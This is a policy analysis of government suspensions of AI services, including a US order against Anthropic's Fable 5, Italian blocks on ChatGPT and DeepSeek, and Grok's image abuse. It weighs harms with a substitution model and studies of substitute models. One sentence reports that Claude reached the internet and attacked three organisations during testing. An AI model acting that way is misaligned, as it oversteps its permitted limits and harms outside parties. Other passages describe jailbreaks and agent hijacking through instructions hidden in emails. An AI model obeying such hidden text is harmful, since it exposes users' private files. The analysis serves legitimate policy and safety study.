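EU law already favours giving time for repairs in less serious cases. When a high-risk AI system has a formal fault, such as missing documents, the authority first sets a deadline for fixing it, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 83*. If a system breaks the Act's requirements and presents a risk to people, national authorities can still give its operator up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it, according to Springlex's *Article 79*.

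Some users need exemptions from the first day, starting with the people who have to fix the fault. Rozenshtein warned that nationality-based controls could lock out some of the researchers needed to repair the model, and Commerce did not exempt Anthropic's foreign employees until 26 June, two weeks into the suspension. Security teams and emergency services are also good candidates. An authority should refuse an exemption if the service endangers the critical users, for instance by leaking a hospital's patient records. The authority may also need to refuse at first if it cannot quickly check who qualifies, but it can usually approve a list of known organisations within days.

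Conditions for return work best as tests that an outsider can repeat. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested that Commerce publish the nature of the threat, the steps needed to remove it and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness. In the Grok cases, governments relied mainly on X's assurances. They could have required Grok to refuse a set of test prompts, though the set must be large enough. If a chatbot refuses all 43 prompts in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 7%. After 300 refusals in a row, a rate above 1% becomes unlikely. (The rough upper limit is 3 divided by the number of prompts, at the usual 95% confidence level.)

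An authority can publish the pass mark but keep the prompts secret, so that the provider can't pass by training the model to refuse just those prompts. In an emergency, it can also suspend the service first and publish the test later. The Garante took 12 days to list its conditions for ChatGPT, which is a reasonable delay if the danger is real.

An order without an expiry date can outlast its reasons because nobody has to justify it again. One model for avoiding this is EU law on online platforms, which lets a court temporarily block a platform over a serious continuing offence that threatens people's lives or safety. Each block normally lasts four weeks before the authorities need to extend it. The EU placed ChatGPT under this law's stricter rules on 31 August (CNA's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026)). An open-ended order is easier to justify when a provider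 refuses to cooperate, as DeepSeek did in Italy, because the provider could otherwise wait for the order to lapse. Even then, the authority could easily renew a fixed-term order.

Urgency can justify delaying a hearing until after an order takes effect, but not skipping it. The US order was the weakest on this point. Commerce can impose a licence requirement on one company by private letter, without public consultation, and the 2018 export-control law exempts its decisions from most ordinary court review. Just Security noted that Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies, but never one this broad. The letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it, four days after the order. A panel of government and outside testers could have compared Fable 5 with other models within a week, and Commerce could have kept the technical details confidential.

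### How a provider can separate its users

| Separate by | Usual method | Cost in privacy | Likely errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country | Internet address | Low; the provider already sees it | VPNs; travellers; offices that connect through another country |
| Nationality | Passport and immigration papers | High | Forged or outdated documents; shared accounts |
| Age | Declaration, selfie or identity document | Low for a declaration, higher for the others | Lies; wrong estimates; adults without documents |
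| Customer type | Contract or list of approved organisations | Low for individuals | Resellers' customers; staff who share access |
| Function | Safety classifier | Software examines every request | Harmless requests blocked; harmful ones missed |

OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses in 2023, but people in Italy could still use the service through a VPN, and Italians could use it abroad. The Garante did not insist on a perfect block, so OpenAI could keep the service running in other countries.

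Age checks trade privacy against accuracy. Asking for a date of birth reveals little, but any child can lie. Yoti's selfie check is off by an average of 1.79 years. If its errors follow a bell curve at every age, nearly one in five 16-year-olds would pass as 18. A provider could admit only people it estimates to be at least 21, which would cut the figure to about one in 80. But about two-thirds of 20-year-olds would then fail and have to show an identity document to use a service they are entitled to use. A provider that complied with Florida's request would face the same choice. OpenAI already runs a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers, but Florida wants minors off ChatGPT entirely, so moving them to that version might not be enough.

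Organisations are easier to check than individuals because a company can vouch for its staff. Commerce relied on this when it let more than 100 approved organisations return to Mythos 5. The method is less reliable when a product reaches users through resellers. Anthropic knows GitHub as a customer but may know nothing about the programmer using Copilot, so GitHub would have to check its own users.

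Separating by function requires no identity check, but it does require examining what people write. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. It admits that this has "real costs" for its relations with customers. A law firm with confidential files, for example, might prefer proving its identity once to letting a provider store its prompts for a month.

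Even a good nationality check might not have let Anthropic keep serving Americans in June. In a hypothetical service with a million foreign users, a check that catches 99% of them would still leave 10,000 with access, and US export law allows civil penalties even for accidental violations. If an order requires a provider to exclude every foreign user and sets heavy penalties, the only safe response is to serve nobody. If the order requires only reasonable steps, the provider can keep most of its customers.

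Authorities could therefore avoid many unnecessary shutdowns by stating how accurate an eligibility check has to be. Commerce could have asked Anthropic to block foreign internet addresses at once and given Anthropic's American business customers two weeks to confirm which staff were eligible. Some foreigners would have kept access during that time, which would have been acceptable unless the government had evidence of an imminent attack.

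To prepare for a suspension order, providers should be able to switch off a single country or function without taking down the rest. They can also approve critical organisations in advance. Collecting every user's passport would be a mistake, because it would create a permanent privacy risk for hundreds of millions of people for the sake of an order that may never come.

### Testing before release

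Governments could also examine a model before anyone depends on it. A few days before the June letter, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein similarly wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Florida is making a comparable request by asking a court to require outside approval of OpenAI's guardrails.

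The practical case for testing before release is strong. If testers find a fault at that stage, the provider can repair it without breaking anyone's product or interrupting anyone's work. The provider can't use existing customers as an argument for leaving the fault alone. The EU has moved partly in this direction, since the Commission can evaluate models before release, according to Stan.

The Trump administration was sceptical of such controls. When it announced in May 2025 that it would drop its predecessor's AI export rule, it argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. The June order weakens that position, because having to withdraw a finished product with only a few hours' warning, as Anthropic did, is a heavier burden than most reviews. But a compulsory review could still delay harmless models, and small companies would find it harder to pay for than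 Anthropic would. Officials could also use it to punish a company they dislike. A California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic in this sense when the Pentagon excluded it.

A more serious objection is that testing misses some faults. Amazon's researchers found their bypass of Fable 5 despite the long testing before its launch. Anthropic warned that withdrawing models over such narrow findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. A review would need to set an acceptable level of risk, such as no universal bypass after a fixed amount of expert testing. The government would have to accept that lesser faults will turn up later, and order repairs when they do.

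Testing a model would also have prevented few of the other suspensions:

| Case | What would have revealed the problem before launch |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Reading the privacy policy and trying to sign up |
| DeepSeek, Italy and South Korea | Checking where the app sent users' data |
| Grok | Asking the new editing feature to undress someone |
| Replika, and companions in China | A trial with a child's account, for sexual messages; dependence takes months to appear |

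X added image editing to a chatbot that was already public, so a review limited to new models would not have covered the change. Regulators would also need to review major new features, which companies release far more often than new models.

Testing can itself cause harm. Stanciuc reported that Claude reached the internet and attacked three organisations while Anthropic was testing it. A law that required more testing would also have to require secure test environments, but the AI Act's research exemption may put those environments outside the Commission's authority.

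## Whether abrupt withdrawal makes people safer

Even a carefully written order can leave people less safe if they replace the suspended service with a more dangerous one. Nobody appears to have measured total harm before, during and after any of the AI suspensions. The best evidence comes from safety tests of likely substitutes and from the effects of American laws that led Pornhub to block users in whole states. This evidence suggests that a suspension can reduce harms that depend on one product, such as those from Grok's public image editing, but does little against harms that many products can cause, such as hacking.

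### The case for each view

Many of the people a service harms can't protect themselves by leaving it. A woman whose photo Grok has altered may not have an account, and she can't take back copies that strangers have saved. While the service runs, the provider keeps its income and any delay in fixing the service harms other people. During a suspension, the provider also loses income from the delay. Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the flaw and put Fable 5 back on general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the legal case for the order, which is that export controls have always covered software and technical knowledge as well as goods, and a frontier model has both civilian and military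 uses.

Critics of suspensions point out that people still want what the service gave them. They may switch to one that lacks the safety staff and reputation to protect that a big provider usually has, and that doesn't respond to regulators as a big provider usually does. Niels Provos, who led security teams at Google and Stripe, said the Fable 5 order gave companies around the world a reason to use Chinese open-weight models, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*.

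Both sides can be right, because a substitute may be safe in one respect and not in another. Gemini, for example, refused the kind of image prompts that Grok accepted from Reuters reporters. But *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request to argue for something harmful, such as joining an extremist group, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never did. On these results, moving people to Gemini would have helped with Grok's images but made things worse if the problem had been extremist persuasion.

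### A simple calculation

Suppose that each use of a service does an average harm of h. After a suspension, a share s of that use stops, a share m moves to an alternative with an average harm of a, and a share v continues despite the order. The shares add up to 1. Average harm was h and is now ma + vh, so it changes by:

m(a − h) − sh

Suspension reduces total harm only if the harm avoided by people who stop using such services exceeds any harm added by people who move to another one. This requires a/h to be below 1 + s/m, where a and h are the harm per user on the alternative and suspended services, and s and m are the shares of users who stop and move. With invented shares of 30% stopping and 50% moving, the threshold is 1.6, so total harm falls only if the alternative is less than 1.6 times as harmful per user.

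| Harm of the alternative, compared with the original | Change in total harm during the suspension |
| --- | --- |
| Half | −55% |
| Equal | −30% |
| 1.6 times | 0 |
| Twice | +20% |
| Three times | +70% |

The share of people who get around the order, v, does not affect the threshold. It only makes the change smaller in either direction, because they carry on as before.

A suspension that temporarily raises harm may still be worthwhile if the service comes back safer. If the alternative is twice as harmful, an 18-day suspension adds 20% of normal harm each day, for a total equal to 3.6 days of normal harm. If repairs then cut harm by 10%, they offset the added harm after 36 days.

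This calculation assumes that the provider would not have made the repairs without the order. If the order only made them happen sooner, it must have brought them forward by at least 36 days to offset the harm from the suspension. The calculation also assumes that everyone who moved to the alternative returns. If a fifth of them stay, the alternative keeps 10% of all use. Total harm is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.01 times its old level, so the suspension never makes up for the harm it caused. In this example, it can do so only if the alternative keeps less than one-eleventh of all use.

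### What the calculation leaves out

The formula doesn't include the service's benefits. If the alternative is 80% as useful as the original, people who switch lose a fifth of the benefit and those who stop using either lose all of it. With the shares above, users lose 40% of the original benefit during the suspension. That loss is small compared with the harm from a service that is producing abusive images of children, but large compared with the harm from an incomplete privacy notice.

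The average effect of a suspension can also differ from its effect on particular groups. A hypothetical companion app might have 10 child users who each suffer 10 units of harm and 90 adult users who each suffer 1, for a total of 190. If closing the app halved the harm to the children but doubled it for the adults, who would lose a companion and find a worse one, the total would rise to 230. Removing only the children would lower the total to 140, because their harm would still halve and the adults' would not change.

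The shares should be calculated for harmful use alone, which may be a tiny part of all use. If 300 of a service's 1,000 users stop, but its 10 criminals all move to other services, then s is 30% for all users but zero for criminals. Harm would then increase if the substitutes suited criminals better than the suspended service did.

Getting round an order can also be riskier than the original use. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, warns that some VPNs, especially free ones, carry serious privacy and security risks. In the example, a VPN that made each use 50% more harmful would add another 10 percentage points of harm and lower the threshold from 1.6 to 1.4.

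### What people did when Pornhub blocked whole states

Since 2023, 25 American states have passed laws that require adult websites to check that visitors are at least 18. In most of those states, Pornhub responded by blocking all visitors. Its two largest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, kept operating without age checks. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses this difference to measure how many people stopped visiting adult sites, switched to other sites or got around the block.

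Their data came from about 550,000 computers and phones whose owners had agreed to let a research company record their browsing. The recording software ran on the device, so it also captured visits made through a VPN. The economists compared devices in 15 affected states with devices in states that Pornhub never blocked or blocked only later.

By the second month, people had given up 21% of the time they used to spend on sites that obeyed the laws and moved another 21% to sites that did not. The remaining 59% stayed on the original sites, which the economists attribute mostly to VPNs. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) Because people gave up as much time as they moved, the laws reduced harm to these adults unless the alternative sites were more than twice as harmful. However, about half of the time spent on the 25 biggest sites had already been on sites that ignored the laws,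 so total time on those 25 sites fell by only 10%.

Results for the first month were less favourable. Total time on adult sites fell by 0.21 minutes per device per week, while time on XVideos and XNXX rose by 0.35 minutes. If those two sites represent all the alternatives, the threshold was about 1.6. In the second month the fall was 0.50 minutes and the rise 0.47, for a threshold of about 2.1. These estimates have wide margins of error, and the first month includes the week in which the block began. But most AI suspensions have ended within a month, so the first-month threshold may be the better guide.

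Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, studied the same laws by comparing Google searches in affected states with those in a weighted mix of other states. According to the magazine Reason, an earlier version found that after three months, searches for the largest site that obeyed the laws had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. Zeve Sanderson, one of the researchers, concluded that the laws seemed to push people towards "potentially less regulated & more dangerous alternatives".

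Search figures can't show how many people moved, because each percentage is measured from a different baseline. Google also judges location by internet address, so a Texan who uses a VPN may drop out of the Texas figures and look like someone who stopped. In the browsing data, about 80% of the affected use continued somewhere, which supports Sanderson's broader point. But nearly three-quarters of that use was on the original sites, not on more dangerous ones.

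### How far this carries over to AI

The closest parallels are ChatGPT in Italy and Grok in Southeast Asia, which people could still reach from a foreign internet address, but a VPN couldn't restore access to Fable 5 because Anthropic had switched it off everywhere. If all the Pornhub visitors who got round the block had instead had to choose another site, s would still have been 21%, but m would have been about 80% and the threshold would have dropped to about 1.3. A complete shutdown can therefore be riskier than one that people can get round when the substitutes are bad.

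People also have different reasons to keep using an AI service than to keep watching pornography. A programmer with a deadline can't easily stop working, so s is probably lower for an AI service. But the Pornhub blocks had no end date, whereas some people who expect an AI service back in two weeks will wait for it.

The study included no minors, and its indirect evidence about them conflicts. Adults aged 18 to 24 stopped less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers might do the same. Yet computers in homes with children showed a larger drop than those in homes without. A regulator can't learn from these figures how teenagers would react to losing a companion chatbot.

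### How safe are the substitutes?

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published a comparison of Chinese and American models in 2025. Its testers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) that anyone could find online. Three DeepSeek models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other misuse in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. If harm were proportional to those rates, a/h would be between about 8 and 20. Even at 8, a suspension that moved people from an American model to DeepSeek would reduce harm only if more than seven people stopped for each one who moved.

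But harm is not proportional to those rates. Most people never try a jailbreak, so for them DeepSeek may be no more dangerous than ChatGPT in this respect. CAISI also ran the DeepSeek models on its own machines, without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its app, so the test is a better guide to a copy hosted on a small website than to the official service.

The DeepSeek models were also much easier to hijack. An attacker hijacks an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email, and can then make it send out private files. The victim is the person who switched models, even if they never meant any harm.

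GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Z.ai released during the Fable 5 suspension, did better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the public hijacking attacks worked on it. It also refused most of 30 requests with an openly criminal purpose, such as writing code to sabotage a system, even when the testers added a jailbreak. But it never refused any of the 10 tasks that involved building a working attack on a browser component for no stated reason, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

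Retraining can remove those refusals from a downloaded copy, so GLM-5.2's weaker abilities limit the danger more reliably. In a fuller version of the attack test, it reached 21% of the possible milestones, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57% for Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. The latter two were tested without their outer layer of safeguards. Still, a criminal may get more out of a mediocre tool that always helps than an excellent one that usually refuses.

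The gap in capability between a suspended model and its unprotected substitutes closes quickly, so it may protect people for less than a year. In July CAISI gave the open-weight Kimi K3 a score of 32% on the same test, about 1.5 times GLM-5.2's score. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills in June matched those of Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier, depending on the kind of test.

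CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which ordered the Fable 5 suspension, and its reports on Chinese models suit a government that wants people to buy American ones. But these findings count against the department's order, because they suggest that some of the people it cut off could switch to less protected models.

### Privacy

The likely substitutes were mostly no worse for privacy than DeepSeek. Koreans who switched to ChatGPT, and Italians who used a DeepSeek model through a European host, avoided the practices the regulators had objected to. Both suspensions therefore reduced harm among people who switched or stopped, but the total reduction was probably small because so many others could keep using DeepSeek.

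The block on ChatGPT protected privacy less than the changes OpenAI made afterwards. It stopped OpenAI from collecting new Italian conversations for four weeks, but it did nothing for people whose data had already been used in training. Some Italians probably exposed more of their browsing by installing a free VPN. The objection form and privacy notices still apply years later, so even a modest improvement from them would outweigh the privacy lost during the block. This comparison doesn't include the losses to programmers and analysts.

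### Abusive images

Many of the people who asked Grok to undress someone were following a craze. A suspension works well for them because they would probably have stopped, or given up when another chatbot refused.

A smaller group of users wants to hurt someone. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that requests for such images were often about power, control and public humiliation as well as sexual interest. Grok made sexualised images in 45 cases in the first Reuters test, and in 17 of them the reporters had told it that they would use the picture to degrade the person, The Independent reported.

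These users can turn to worse services. Ten of the leading nudify sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found over 100 such apps in Apple's and Google's stores. Apple and Google each removed more than two dozen after the group contacted them, according to its *Dangerous by Design*. The images these services produce can be more explicit than Grok's images of people in bikinis, though the user then has to find somewhere to publish them.

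Suppose that suspending Grok stops 60% of abusive requests, while 10% move to nudify sites and 30% continue through VPNs. The suspension would then increase total harm only if the average request to a nudify site did more than seven times as much harm as one to Grok. A difference that large is possible for individual victims but unlikely on average. These shares are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If a third of the requests stopped, a third moved and a third continued, nudify requests would only have to be more than twice as harmful.

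X's own restrictions probably protected more people than the three national blocks, because they also applied to users outside those countries. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of the images from Grok's public account had shown people in minimal clothing, and that this share had fallen to below 10% by 13–14 January. Some of the abuse may have moved to Grok's website and app, where victims were less likely to see and report it.

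### Cyber misuse

Hackers are the users least likely to stop because one model disappears. If 5% of them gave up and 95% switched to another model, the threshold would be about 1.05, so a substitute only slightly more helpful than Fable 5 would increase harm. For the kind of task in Amazon's report, the substitutes were already at least as helpful as Fable 5. Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that attackers in China "kept right at it" with GPT-5.5 and other models. She offered no data, but the safety tests give reason to expect this.

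The best argument for the order is that it might have prevented a rarer and much larger harm. Suppose officials saw a 1% chance that someone would completely break Fable 5's safeguards in those 18 days and cause $10 billion of damage that no other model could have helped cause. The expected harm would then be $100 million, which could outweigh a lot of interrupted work. If the chance were one in 100,000, the expected harm would be only $100,000. The government has published no estimate, and the long tests before release found no complete bypass.

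The suspension also delayed defenders, who have limited time because open-weight models are catching up. AISI advises people who have the best closed models to act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. The June order took Mythos 5 away from some of the people best placed to do this. *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by AI Village, which organises public attacks on AI models, adds that many independent programmers now rely on AI to patch their software before attackers strike. Many of these programmers are not American, but Americans use their software.

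For ordinary cyber misuse, the order probably did not reduce harm and may have increased it. Any increase can't have been large, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days.

### Emotional dependence

Stopping use of a companion chatbot can itself be harmful. The formula counts no further harm once a person stops, but the closures at Doubao and Qwen left some users grieving. If the grief is worse than the dependence was, a closure will increase harm for a time, even if nobody gets around it. Over a longer period, the closure could still help someone who uses the time to see friends again.

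The alternatives also vary from one user to the next. Maoxiang's advertisements and pressure to pay could make it worse than Doubao for a dependent adult, although these interruptions might also shorten the conversations. A child who moved from a romantic companion to a general assistant that refuses romantic conversations would clearly be better off, but the closure could seriously harm a child who moved to a small app with no age check.

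China's ban on virtual partners for minors is therefore easier to defend than shutting down everyone's characters. For adults, nobody knows s, m or a well enough to say whether total harm rose or fell.

### Leverage and deterrence

A threat of suspension can prompt repairs without pushing anyone to a worse service, but providers will take it seriously only if regulators sometimes carry it out. Part of the value of a suspension therefore comes from how other providers respond. In the example above, suppose nine other services of the same size each reduce harm by 1% because they fear suspension. Together with the 10% reduction from the repair, this prevents harm equal to 19% of one service's daily total and cuts the time needed to offset the suspension's harm from 36 days to 19.

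Deterrence works best if providers know what to avoid. Any company can see that it should not launch a tool that digitally undresses strangers, or train on personal data without telling people. Companies will find it much harder to learn from the Fable 5 order, because the government never said how strong the safeguards had to be. AI Village, which accepts that states may regulate AI, argued that nobody could consistently apply a standard of perfect jailbreak resistance, since every model would fail it.

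A company that can't tell where the limit is may block too much. Moussouris says the makers of every American model are now under pressure to do so. She says two earlier export controls had similar side effects. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, so browsers shipped with weak encryption that criminals could break. In 2013 an international agreement on "intrusion software" used such broad language that it threatened to delay the sharing of information about security flaws. She helped renegotiate it, as she recounts in her June article for Luta Security.

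Fable 5 itself shows some evidence of this drawback. When the AI company Mercor retested the model after its return, its score on a set of software engineering tasks had dropped by about 10 points, to 54.8%. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* attributes the drop to the new classifier, which passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Opus scored 45.3%, so the repair removed about half of Fable 5's lead over Opus. Scores on professional tasks with little coding hardly changed, which fits this explanation. No comparable figures seem to exist for other companies' models, so Moussouris's wider claim remains unproven.

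### Reporting flaws

The US order gave people who find flaws a new reason to keep quiet. After Amazon reported the bypass, its own customers lost access to the model. Axios questioned why Amazon would so badly harm a company in which it had invested so heavily. The next company that finds a flaw might tell only the provider, or nobody. A company that wants to hurt a rival might instead report a minor flaw straight to officials.

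Vague anti-hacking laws already discourage useful research by exposing well-meaning people to prosecution, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security. The dispute over Fable 5 added a political risk for independent researchers. Axios reported that the administration was portraying the outside researcher who had assessed Amazon's findings for Anthropic as a "radical Democrat". Experts who see this may decline to give the second opinions that regulators need to decide which reports are serious.

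Anthropic has since opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and promised in its redeployment announcement to have staff monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. The government is setting up a clearinghouse that would probably sort such reports, although Axios noted that several experts had recently left the White House. It is too early to tell whether people are reporting more or fewer flaws. It would help to give providers a fixed time to repair any flaw a tester reports privately before a service can be suspended, unless someone is already using the flaw to cause serious harm.

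Companies may also become less open about the risks of their products, since an official held Anthropic's warning about possible bypasses against the company. A forum post, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, argues that the order made the world less safe by slowing the most safety-focused company. A nineteen-day suspension is too short to support much of that argument. A lasting habit of saying less about known risks would do more damage than the delay.

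### Trust in regulators

People are more likely to obey an order, and less likely to look for a way round it, if they think it is fair. This is plausible but untested for AI suspensions. The order against ChatGPT was unpopular on X in Italy, but sceptics could check the Garante's reasons and demands. Users of Fable 5 had nothing comparable to check, which is why AI Village asked for a more open process. A hidden process is also bad for officials, because outsiders cannot confirm it when they are right.

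### Models that nobody can recall

A suspension also helps companies market models that no government can switch off, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2. Gordon quoted Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, who expected companies and governments to look at models from outside the United States until Washington explained its criteria. Sung Kim, founder of the South Korean company Upstage, called AI a "strategic national asset" and said the country should become as self-reliant as possible.

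The demand for models that can't be suddenly withdrawn is reasonable, and meeting it does not always make people less safe. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers keeps patient data on site and can't lose access to the model overnight. But if someone finds a serious flaw, no provider can repair every copy, and some people will deliberately keep using the flawed version. Regulators' next suspension order would also reach fewer users.

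The OpenRouter data from June show no clear move away from Anthropic, so the permanent shift was probably well below the one-eleventh of use at which the suspension in the example no longer has a net benefit. The data are weak evidence about governments, which take years to choose and build national systems. South Korea had also started its competition for Korean-language models before the order, so even a later boom in national AI would be hard to attribute to 19 days without Fable 5.
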